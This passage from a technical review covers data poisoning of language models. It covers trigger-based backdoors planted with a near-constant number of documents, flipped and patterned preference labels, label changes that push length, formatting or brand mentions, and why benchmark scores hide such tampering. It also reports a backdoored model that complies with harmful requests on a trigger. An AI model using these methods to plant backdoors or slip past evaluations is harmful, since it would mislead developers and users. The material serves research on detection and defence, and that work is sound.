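| Tests | Recommends an MRI scan: 45.5 → 97.0 | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Two of the nine differences in benchmark scores are too large to fit Yang and colleagues' description of the scores as being on the same level. The vaccination model's drop on MedMCQA is 3.7 standard errors and the medication model's drop on PubMedQA is 3.1, based on their published standard errors. Both exceed the 2.8 that a Bonferroni correction for nine tests requires.

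Even so, a team could not safely have attributed the drops to poisoned data. The three clean models differed by up to 6.1 points on PubMedQA, nearly as much as the largest drop, and the poisoned model that ordered unnecessary tests scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. The poisoning was also extreme, since every training answer for the poisoned models was corrupt. The patient notes, by contrast, immediately revealed the poisoning in all three poisoned models.

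### Why the share of poisoned data is a poor guide

Alber and colleagues assumed that a larger training set would need proportionally more poison. They used 2,000 articles for 100 billion tokens, and TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 20 times as many tokens (2 trillion) would take 40,000.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were generally trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual amount of training text for the smallest model and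 only 0.00016% for the largest.

A limit of 0.001% poisoned text would allow about 70 of these documents in the smallest model's training data, fewer than the 100 that failed. It would allow about 1,500 in the largest model's, six times the number that worked.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. The curves they fitted to such results imply that attacking a dataset a hundred times larger takes only a few more poisoned examples.

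One likely reason is that clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the planted behaviour. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note, which may offset any dilution. The poisoned share matters again when clean examples cover the same situations as the poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned answers about the same kind of patient notes, and the harmful behaviour grew stronger as the poisoned share rose. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off only when that share reached around 75%.

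The share also affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. In a simple theory, the damage grows with ε². A fully trained clean model sits at the lowest point of its loss, where the slope is zero. Poison shifts its parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and close to the lowest point the loss rises with the square of that distance. The damage they measured instead followed a power law,

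$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

with an exponent a that was not a whole number and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than a typical attacker would and did not test any backdoors, so their result complements that of Souly and colleagues without confirming or refuting it.

Together, the two results suggest that average scores become less informative about poisoning as training sets grow. The backdoor works about equally well in the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, although the 250 poisoned documents' share of the training data falls about 22-fold between them. If general damage followed a power law in that share, it would also fall about 22-fold with an exponent of 1, and nearly 500-fold with an exponent of 2.

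### How the backdoored models scored

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoored version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on eight standard benchmarks. Its scores ranged from 1.0 point below the clean model's to 0.6 points above. The largest difference was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the clean model's published score and its score in their rerun differed by 1.5 points.

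In another comparison, a poisoned model outscored a clean one on three capability tests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused harmful requests without it. They fine-tuned a clean reference model on 1,000 harmless examples. On 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and the clean reference 50%.

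The fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions, so both models became worse at answering with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model declined less because its training data was more varied. A team that compared the poisoned model only with the original model would have seen a 20-point drop and might have suspected the data for the wrong reason. Comparing it with the clean reference avoids that mistake, but makes the poisoned data look better than the clean data.

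XSTest, a test of excessive caution, was just as misleading. It includes harmless requests that sound harmful, and the poisoned model refused 39% of them, compared with 29% for the clean reference and 6% for the original model. With 100 questions, the gap between the two fine-tuned models could be chance. Either way, a reader couldn't tell from these figures that the poisoned model stops refusing when a trigger is present.

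### Limits of the near-constant number

The 250-document result covers a narrow set of conditions. The planted behaviour was simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, would need more examples. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. When they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the number of examples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. A dataset with fewer than 250 poisoned examples may therefore still be unsafe.

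Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples lowered the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, this training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot target it as precisely. Earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors survive ordinary safety training.

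### What carries over to preference labels

The blind spots of benchmarks carry over directly, and so does the arithmetic of random errors, with K set to 2.

The figure of 250 does not apply to preference labels, because models learn from them differently. A poisoned document contains the text the attacker wants the model to write. DPO comes closest to this, but an attacker who can only flip labels cannot add their own text. With a separate reward model, the assistant must also produce the unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning before the reward can strengthen it. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that is missing from those prompts, the assistant may never learn it, even though the reward model has.

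Preference data also contains honest labels that may contradict the poisoned ones. A rare trigger will have few such honest labels, so the number of poisoned labels may matter most, as it did for Souly and colleagues. A common subject will have many, so the share of labels that are poisoned may matter more, as it did for Yang and colleagues. Experiments on preference data are needed to settle this. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of attacks on fine-tuning and preference data, including PoisonBench, and found that none had examined how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned examples, and that many reported only the percentage of examples that were poisoned.

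## Flipped preference labels: how many a score can hide

The simplest way to corrupt preference data is to flip some labels without changing the text. The effect on scores depends on how many labels are flipped and, even more, on whether the flips follow a pattern. A short calculation shows why accuracy falls so slowly when the flips are random.

### Why random flips leave the ranking intact

Suppose labelers prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label then has the same chance e of flipping. The dataset records A as the winner if a labeler picks A and the label stays intact, or if a labeler picks B and the label flips. The probability of this is

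$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The same formula described how faulty test labels distort measured accuracy. Here it applies to the training labels. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so an answer that most labelers preferred still gets most of the recorded labels. For example, with p = 0.70 and e = 0.30, p' is 0.58. A reward model with enough data would still score A above B and would order every other pair as most labelers did, so its pairwise accuracy on clean test labels would not fall.

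Flipped labels do shrink the reward margin. At 30% flips, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.58, and the margin falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Large margins shrink the most, because p' cannot exceed 1 − e, which limits the margin to log((1 − e)/e). That limit is 2.2 at 10% flips and 0.85 at 30%. The refusal to give out a singer's address had a margin of 9.16 in Wang and colleagues' reward models, and 30% flips would reduce it to 0.85. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant less, because the differences in reward shrink while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same.

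Flips also make the labels less informative. A flip rate of e multiplies a majority's lead over one half by 1 − 2e, while the random error in a share estimated from n labels falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Detecting the lead as clearly as before therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this rule, 160,000 labels with 30% flips carry roughly as much information as 26,000 clean ones. The rule is most accurate when labelers are almost evenly split, and at p = 0.70 the factor for 30% flips is about 7.

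### Accuracy as a percentage of the peak

In an early test published in 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped randomly chosen preference labels in four public datasets and trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy.

One reason is that many datasets contain more labels than a reward model needs. On HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Shen and colleagues reached 95% of the final accuracy with 10 to 25% of the labels. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about 16% of the information, which is within that range. But the models trained on the flipped HH-RLHF labels kept only 79 to 93% of their peak, so the flips did somewhat more damage than the loss of information suggests.

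A percentage of the peak also makes the damage look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Suppose a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%. Guessing would still score 71% of that peak. If the model keeps 88.6% of its peak, as the smallest model did on HH-RLHF, its accuracy is 62%, and it has lost 8 of its 20 points above guessing. At 78.9%, the worst result, accuracy would be 55%, and about three quarters of the advantage over guessing would be gone.

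Scores on RewardBench also stayed fairly stable until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, most clearly on the chat and safety sections. On the reasoning and harder chat sections, most of the models scored too low even with clean labels for a decline to show. The models' predicted probabilities did move towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, fastest with HH-RLHF and a dataset of choices from Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have contained more noise to begin with.

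### A closer look at one dataset

Wenbin Wu ran a more detailed experiment for *Aligning to Illusions*, using all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels. Wu trained reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter model that processes text but does not generate it, and from Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. Wu ran each DeBERTa setting with five seeds and each Gemma setting with three.

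Flipping 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9, 2.5, 4.5 and 17.4 points. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the model can only guess, so 17.4 points is the clean model's whole advantage over guessing. Flipping 10% of the labels removed about a twentieth of that advantage, 20% about a seventh and 30% about a quarter. The paper describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which fits the result at 10% better than the result at 30%.

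The average reward margin fell faster. In curves fitted to the results, it halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. By the formula above, a model that fitted the recorded labels exactly would lose at least half its margin at a flip rate of 25%, since a flip rate of e multiplies every margin by at most 1 − 2e. Gemma's margin halved at a higher rate than that, perhaps because a single pass through the data is too short for the model to reach the margins that clean labels would support.

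Many rankings can also change with little effect on accuracy. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa reversed the clean model's ranking on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two clean models with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not have caused all of these changes. With 30% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa reversed the ranking on 20% of the pairs.

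As the labels became less informative, the models relied more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. Even the models trained on 50% flips tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. An assistant trained to maximise such scores might learn to write longer answers without becoming more helpful.

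Whether a team would notice flipped labels depends on its test set. Suppose it has 1,000 clean test pairs, and the old and new reward models disagree on about 16% of them. The 2.5-point drop from 20% flips is then two standard errors, which a paired comparison would find significant only about half the time. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 20% is 32,000 labels. With all 8,552 test pairs, the team would almost certainly notice the drop, but about a third of Wu's own paired comparisons failed to detect a flip rate of 10%, or 16,000 labels. These comparisons also require a clean reference model, which a team with a suspect batch may not have.

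Large errors have gone unnoticed in practice. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers rated by a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, yet nobody found the bug until someone inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Close calls and clear cases

Random flips affect clear cases and close calls equally. Wu also trained models after flipping the 30% of labels with the largest reward margins (the clear cases) or the 30% with the smallest (the close calls). Flipping the clear cases left most of the average margin intact, while flipping the close calls nearly eliminated it in both kinds of model. DeBERTa reversed the clean model's ranking on 40% of test pairs when the close calls were flipped, compared with 23% when the clear cases were. It had reversed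 44% when half of all labels were flipped at random.

Wu argues that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is consistent with how correct labels behave, since their gradients shrink as the margin grows. But a flipped label on a clear pair keeps producing a large gradient, so the argument does not explain why those flips did so little damage.

The result is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved when they reversed the labels on the lowest-margin fifth of the same data. Ten reward models tended to contradict the labels on those pairs. Wu's lowest-margin pairs may have been mostly correctly labeled, with neither response clearly better. It will remain unclear which flips do the most harm until someone repeats the comparison with both ways of choosing pairs.

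### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu tested whether weaker reward models lead to worse answers by using them in Best-of-N, a method that selects the highest-scoring of N answers. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and scored it with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels.

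When a clean reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the judge's score was 0.335 higher than for a single answer. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the selected answers were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on 50% flips, gave its selected answers higher scores as it had more answers to choose from.

This would happen whatever the scores measured, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. If the scores were normally distributed noise, the best of 64 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A team that monitors only its reward model's scores during optimisation would therefore see them rise steadily either way.

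The judge in this test was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so it shares that dataset's faults, including a mild bias towards long answers. Best-of-N also leaves the assistant unchanged, and Wu did not run reinforcement learning, so the test does not show what happens when the assistant is optimised against faulty scores for many updates.

It is also unclear how well the flip rates apply to other systems. Wu notes that production reward models typically have at least 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in the experiment, halving the margin took twice as many flips for the larger of the two models. HH-RLHF also contained wrong labels before any were flipped. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong, randomly flipping 16.3% of all labels would raise the share of wrong ones to about a third.

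### Labels that also record the strength of a preference

Some labelers record which of two answers they prefer and by how much. Labels in the HelpSteer2 dataset run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for a tie. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B with a loss function designed for graded labels. They then replaced some of the labels with randomly drawn levels and tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark with sections on chat, maths, code and safety.

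Replacing a label does not always flip it. If the original label favoured one answer, three of the seven levels favour the other answer, three favour the same one and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore flips only about 21% of all labels. The second column of the table gives the percentage flipped in each setting, and the last two columns give average accuracy in percent.

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
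|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With 11% of the labels reversed, the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points, while the RM-Bench score did not fall. The RM-Bench score had less room to fall because the clean model was only about 15 points above guessing. On RM-Bench's code section, the clean model scored 51.5%, and the score stayed between 48.9% and 51.8% in all of these settings because the model had never learned to judge code.

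Scores on a single section can also rank the datasets in the wrong order. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the model scored 80.4% with clean labels, 61.9% with half of them replaced, 72.4% with three quarters replaced, and 66.8% when every label was random. Afsharrad and colleagues don't estimate how much these scores vary between seeds, so the ups and downs may be due to chance.

Another experiment moved labels up or down by one level. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% regardless of the share of labels moved. This is weak evidence that a reward model can tolerate flips, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

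### Accuracy and answer quality under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model. The same network ranks test pairs and writes answers, so researchers can measure both. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They measured accuracy on clean test pairs. To measure answer quality, they used another developer's reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO models trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the answers were equally good by this measure.

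After two passes through the data, flipping 30% of the labels reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 65.3% and the win rate from 50.0% to 34.5%. After one pass, accuracy rose with the flip rate, from 64.7% to 65.9%, while the win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.4%. A team that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the flips did no harm.

The formula for random flips probably explains this. Flips preserve the order of the two answers, which is all that accuracy measures, but they shrink the margin between them. In DPO, the margin reflects how far the assistant has moved from its starting copy, so a smaller margin means it has learned less of the preferred behaviour. The shorter training run also produced lower win rates at every flip rate, which fits this explanation.

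### When flips follow a pattern

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, found a much steeper loss of accuracy with DPO. They also used UltraFeedback and a model of similar size (Pythia-1B), but they chose which labels to flip with a formula rather than at random. The formula gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the length of its answers and how likely the model was to write them. They flipped the label of every pair whose probability exceeded a threshold, so the wrong labels were concentrated on certain kinds of pair.

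Within such a group, far more than half of the labels are flipped, so the model learns the opposite of what people prefer. If this affects a share e of the test pairs and the model keeps its original accuracy a on the rest, its accuracy on clean labels is (1 − e)a + e(1 − a).

The table compares this prediction with Xu and colleagues' DPO results, in percent. It includes HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the preferred and rejected answers are much easier to tell apart. The second column shows Luo and colleagues' results for random flips.

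| Flip rate | Random flips, UltraFeedback | Patterned flips, UltraFeedback | Prediction | Patterned flips, HH_Golden | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7 | 68.2 | | 98.9 | |
| 10% | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 93.5 | 89.1 |
| 20% | 64.8 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 83.5 | 79.3 |
| 30% | 65.3 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| 40% | | 51.9 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 59.8 |

The prediction is off by at most five points, which suggests that the pattern accounts for most of the difference between the two studies. Model size may matter too. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, DPO's accuracy was still 73.9% with 20% patterned flips and 65.0% with 40%.

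Simulations by Luo and colleagues support the same explanation. They represented preferences as an arrow in a space of answer features. The arrow's direction determines the ranking, and its length determines the margins. Random flips shortened the fitted arrow but did not systematically change its direction in their main test. Flips tied to an irrelevant feature did change the direction when that feature had a skewed distribution, and with 40% of the labels flipped, no method they tried recovered the right direction.

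Win rates are harder to predict. With HH_Golden, Xu and colleagues measured how often the trained assistant's answers beat those it gave before preference training. Patterned flips of 10% cut this win rate from 87% to 34%, although accuracy fell by only 5 points. With UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% at a flip rate of 20% but rose back to 64% at a flip rate of 40%, where accuracy was close to chance. The features behind the flips may sometimes push answers towards what the AI judge favours. Xu and colleagues also cite Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that a 10% increase in flips could cut the win rate by 30%. This is a steeper fall than Luo and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the assistants were compared against different models.

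### Training methods that tolerate flips

Several variants of DPO try to limit the damage. The simplest, conservative DPO (cDPO), assumes that a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong and mixes the loss for each label with the loss for its reverse. A label's pull is then proportional to 1 − P − ε, compared with 1 − P in standard DPO, where P is the probability the model gives the recorded choice. If ε is 0.3, the label stops pulling when P reaches 0.7 and pulls the other way above that. Robust DPO (rDPO) adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the standard pull, which widens the margins to offset the shrinkage that flips cause.

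Two newer methods treat each pair separately. PLC-DPO estimates how likely each label is to be correct, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, leaves a label alone if the model's ranking of the pair matches it or contradicts it only mildly. If the ranking strongly contradicts the label, RW-DPO gives the label less weight or even reverses the label. Luo and colleagues compared all of these methods with 30% of labels flipped at random, giving cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

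| Method | Accuracy on clean test pairs | Win rate against DPO on original labels |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66.9% | 29.9% |
| DPO | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | 64.3% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 61.2% | 55.1% |
| PLC-DPO | 61.0% | 54.0% |

The methods with the highest accuracy produced the worst answers. A team choosing by accuracy would have picked cDPO, whose answers won less than a third of the comparisons. The results for cDPO and rDPO are consistent with margins mattering more than the ranking, since cDPO compresses the margins and rDPO stretches them. However, all the win rates come from one AI judge, and another might rank the methods differently.

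PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat ordinary DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels, so their advantage does not depend on correcting flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and intact labels. RW-DPO distinguished the two better, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were intact. A good result from one of these methods therefore does not prove that it found the corrupted labels.

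Any method can learn only so much from a single label. Suppose a method correctly estimates that 70% of people prefer answer A, but the label favors B. The label may have been flipped, or it may come from one of the 30% who prefer B. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and intact labels are equally common, even the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong 30% of the time. Finding every flip in a dataset of n labels requires a margin of roughly log n on every pair, or about 12 for HH-RLHF. Even the singer's address, with a margin of 9.16, is below that threshold.

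Patterned flips give a method more evidence to learn from, because many pairs share the same fault. FA-DPO, proposed by Xu and colleagues, estimates a flip probability for each pair from its features while it trains the assistant. With 40% patterned flips, it reached 70.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback, while DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other methods scored between 48 and 54%. The test favoured FA-DPO because it uses the same type of formula that Xu and colleagues used to create the flips, although they made the task harder by letting it see only the lengths of the answers. It has not yet been shown to work on flips that follow a different rule.

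An attacker can choose flips that no such formula accounts for. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* therefore proposes removing the K pairs whose flips would do the most damage, or giving them less weight, whether or not their labels were actually flipped. In a simplified model of DPO, a flip shifts each training update by an amount that depends only on how much the features of the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate this amount before training without knowing whether the label is correct.

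This limits the harm from any set of up to K flips, but it also discards correct labels, often the most informative ones. The developer must also supply K, the upper limit on the number of flips. A team with a batch of uncertain origin doesn't know that limit and can't infer it from an accuracy score that barely changes between 0% and 10% flips.

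## Labels altered to promote a particular behaviour

Some attackers want to give an assistant a new habit, such as longer answers, praise for a brand or a political slant, so they alter labels to favour that behaviour consistently. Random flips conflict with one another and with the honest labels, which makes the reward model less confident about everything. With consistent changes, the reward model can stay confident while it learns an extra rule. The patterned flips that Xu and colleagues tested were also consistent, but they reversed judgements that a test set scores, and accuracy fell. A rule about brands or length affects accuracy much less because few test items depend on it.

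### How a few labels teach a rule

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 labels includes 2,000 pairs in which only one answer uses bold text, and labelers preferred that answer in half of them. Flipping a random 1% of all labels changes about 20 of these, roughly ten in each direction, so the reward model still does not learn to favour bold text. If an attacker instead flips 500 labels, or 0.5% of the total, from the plain answer to the bold one, the split becomes 1,500 to 500. A reward model that fits these labels will add about log 3, or 1.1, to the score of any answer with bold text, which is more than the 0.85 margin an answer gets when 70% of labelers prefer it.

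Pairwise accuracy hardly changes, because the bonus for bold text cancels out in the 98% of pairs where both answers use it or neither does. If the bonus caused the wrong verdict in a quarter of the remaining pairs, accuracy would fall by half a percentage point.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair with bold text from a set of at most 71,600 preference labels, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer used bold text. They tested the reward models on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the bold text. The model trained without the added pairs preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. This rose to 66% when the added pairs made up 0.35% of the set, and to 88% when they made up 0.7%, or about 500 pairs at most.

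Such a rule would barely affect RewardBench scores. Zhang and colleagues found that exactly one answer uses bold text in 1.4% of the test pairs in the chat section and in about 0.5% or less in the others. In those chat pairs, the answer with bold text was always correct, so a bias toward bold text could even raise a reward model's score there. They also compared a reward model that had learned strong formatting preferences from ordinary data with one trained to ignore formatting. The first preferred bold text in 89% of otherwise identical pairs and lists in 92.5%, while the second was close to 50% on both. When the few RewardBench pairs that differed in formatting were excluded, the two models scored within 1.5 points of each other in three sections, and the model without the bias scored 4.6 points higher in the fourth, reasoning.

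A weak preference in the labels can still decide many of a reward model's comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer used jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. This is a margin of only 0.18, but a reward model that learned it would always rank the answer with jargon higher when the two were otherwise equal. Four reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon. Further training against five such biases reduced the average gap between the models' preferences and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while the overall RewardBench score stayed about the same.

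### Longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make an assistant's answers longer, which costs customers more if they pay by the token. Their method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs and left the text unchanged. Every flipped label had originally favoured the shorter answer, and the two answers in each flipped pair differed a lot in length but little in safety. The team then trained a reward model and an assistant from LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

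The last column of the table shows a comparison called Random Flip. Its pairs were chosen at random, but only from those in which labelers had preferred the shorter answer, so these flips all favored the longer answer too.

| Measurement | Clean labels | RankPoison | Random Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Test pairs in which the longer answer scores higher | 41.5% | 50.2% | 46.1% |
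| Average length of the assistant's answers, in tokens | 63 | 86 | 74 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

Safety accuracy stayed nearly flat. RankPoison lowered it by one point, a drop that a test on 1,000 pairs would usually not detect. Random Flip changed it the least, lowering it by less than 0.1 points, but caused the largest increase in harm, nearly doubling the share of harmful answers. A chat win rate would not have revealed a problem either. GPT-4 judged the RankPoison model's answer more helpful on 18% of prompts and the clean model's on 12%, and scored the rest as ties.

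Measuring answer length would have revealed the change. The poisoned assistant's answers were 36% longer on average, and longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts. If the two models were equally likely to give the longer answer, 73 out of 100 would be 4.6 standard errors above the expected 50, so comparing word counts on 100 prompts would have been enough. But longer answers don't prove poisoning, since random flips also made Wu's reward models favour length. A team can use a jump in length to decide which labels to inspect.

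RankPoison had to flip at least 3% of the labels to make answers longer, and flipping 1% failed. Zhang and colleagues needed less than 1% to promote bold text. This is probably because nearly every pair of answers differs in length, so many honest labels contradicted the preference for longer answers, while no honest label in the other experiment involved bold text. This explanation fits the results on rare triggers and common subjects in supervised learning, but the two experiments used different data and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

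The target can be any feature that some answers have and others lack. In another test, Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the assistant's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. As a simple defence against the length attack, they discarded the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted worst. This removed about two fifths of the added length, but the share of harmful answers rose to 12%. The answers in each flipped pair differed little in safety, so the reward model probably fitted many of these pairs too well for the filter to catch them, and the filter may have discarded useful safety labels instead.

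### Mentions of a brand or a cause

A data supplier can also write new answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted pairs that favoured positive or negative mentions of six targets: Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. They added 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 on helpfulness in HH-RLHF (4.6%) and 3,500 to the 349,000 (1%) in SHP, a dataset drawn from votes on Reddit. Most of the planted answers closely resembled a good answer from the original data but added a mention of the target.

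Poisoning barely changed the reward models' accuracy on clean preference pairs. On HH-RLHF, the clean model scored 71.8% and the poisoned models averaged the same. On SHP, accuracy went from 72.6% to 72.7%. The SHP test set has about 18,000 pairs, enough to detect a drop of about one point, so a small test set cannot explain the SHP result. The clean pairs rarely concern the planted rule. When Baumgärtner and colleagues compared planted answers with the good answers they were based on, the clean HH-RLHF model preferred the planted answer 22% of the time and the poisoned models did so 88% of the time.

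The assistant was a language model with 11 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate the preferred answers, including planted ones. In each of three further rounds, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and then trained on the one that the poisoned reward model ranked highest. For six of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone, the table gives the percentage of prompts for which the top-ranked answer mentioned the target in the intended tone.

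| Dataset, target and tone | After imitation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Coca-Cola, positive | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| HH-RLHF, refugees, positive | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| HH-RLHF, Shell, negative | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, negative | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SHP, Pfizer, positive | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| SHP, Coca-Cola, positive | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

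The rapid growth comes from choosing among many answers. If 3% of an assistant's answers mention a brand, the chance that at least one of 32 mentions it is 62%, and a reward model that scores such mentions highly will usually pick that answer. The assistant then trains on it and mentions the brand more often in the next round. If 0.5% of answers mention the brand, the chance is 15%, so the mentions may never become common.

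By the team's criteria, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Negative mentions were harder to plant than positive ones. Every attack with a rate above 5.3% after imitation succeeded, while some with lower rates succeeded and others failed. For example, Refugees on HH-RLHF and Coca-Cola on SHP both started at about 3%, but one ended near 100% and the other at 6%.

Counting names in the assistant's answers would have exposed most of the successful attacks, often before the first round of selection. Without guessing the target, a team could run the same prompts through the old and new assistants and list the names whose frequency had risen most. Testing the reward model with a brand similar to the target might also have helped. When each target was replaced with a similar one, such as Coca-Cola with Pepsi, the poisoned HH-RLHF models still preferred the answer with the mention in 64% of pairs.

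Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the data for imitation and the data for the reward model from different sources. When they had a clean reward model rank the poisoned assistant's answers, it seldom chose an answer containing a mention until most of the answers contained one.

### Honest labels on biased answers

An assistant can pick up an unwanted habit from feedback even if every label is correct. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed this by changing the model that writes the answers labelers compare. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to write some answers that were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject, and others that were unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. In the main experiment, the model followed this pattern mostly when the prompt contained "can you", a phrase that appears in a fifth of HH-RLHF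 prompts.

The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1, standing in for human labelers, ranked each set of four by quality, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human judges produced nearly the same imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

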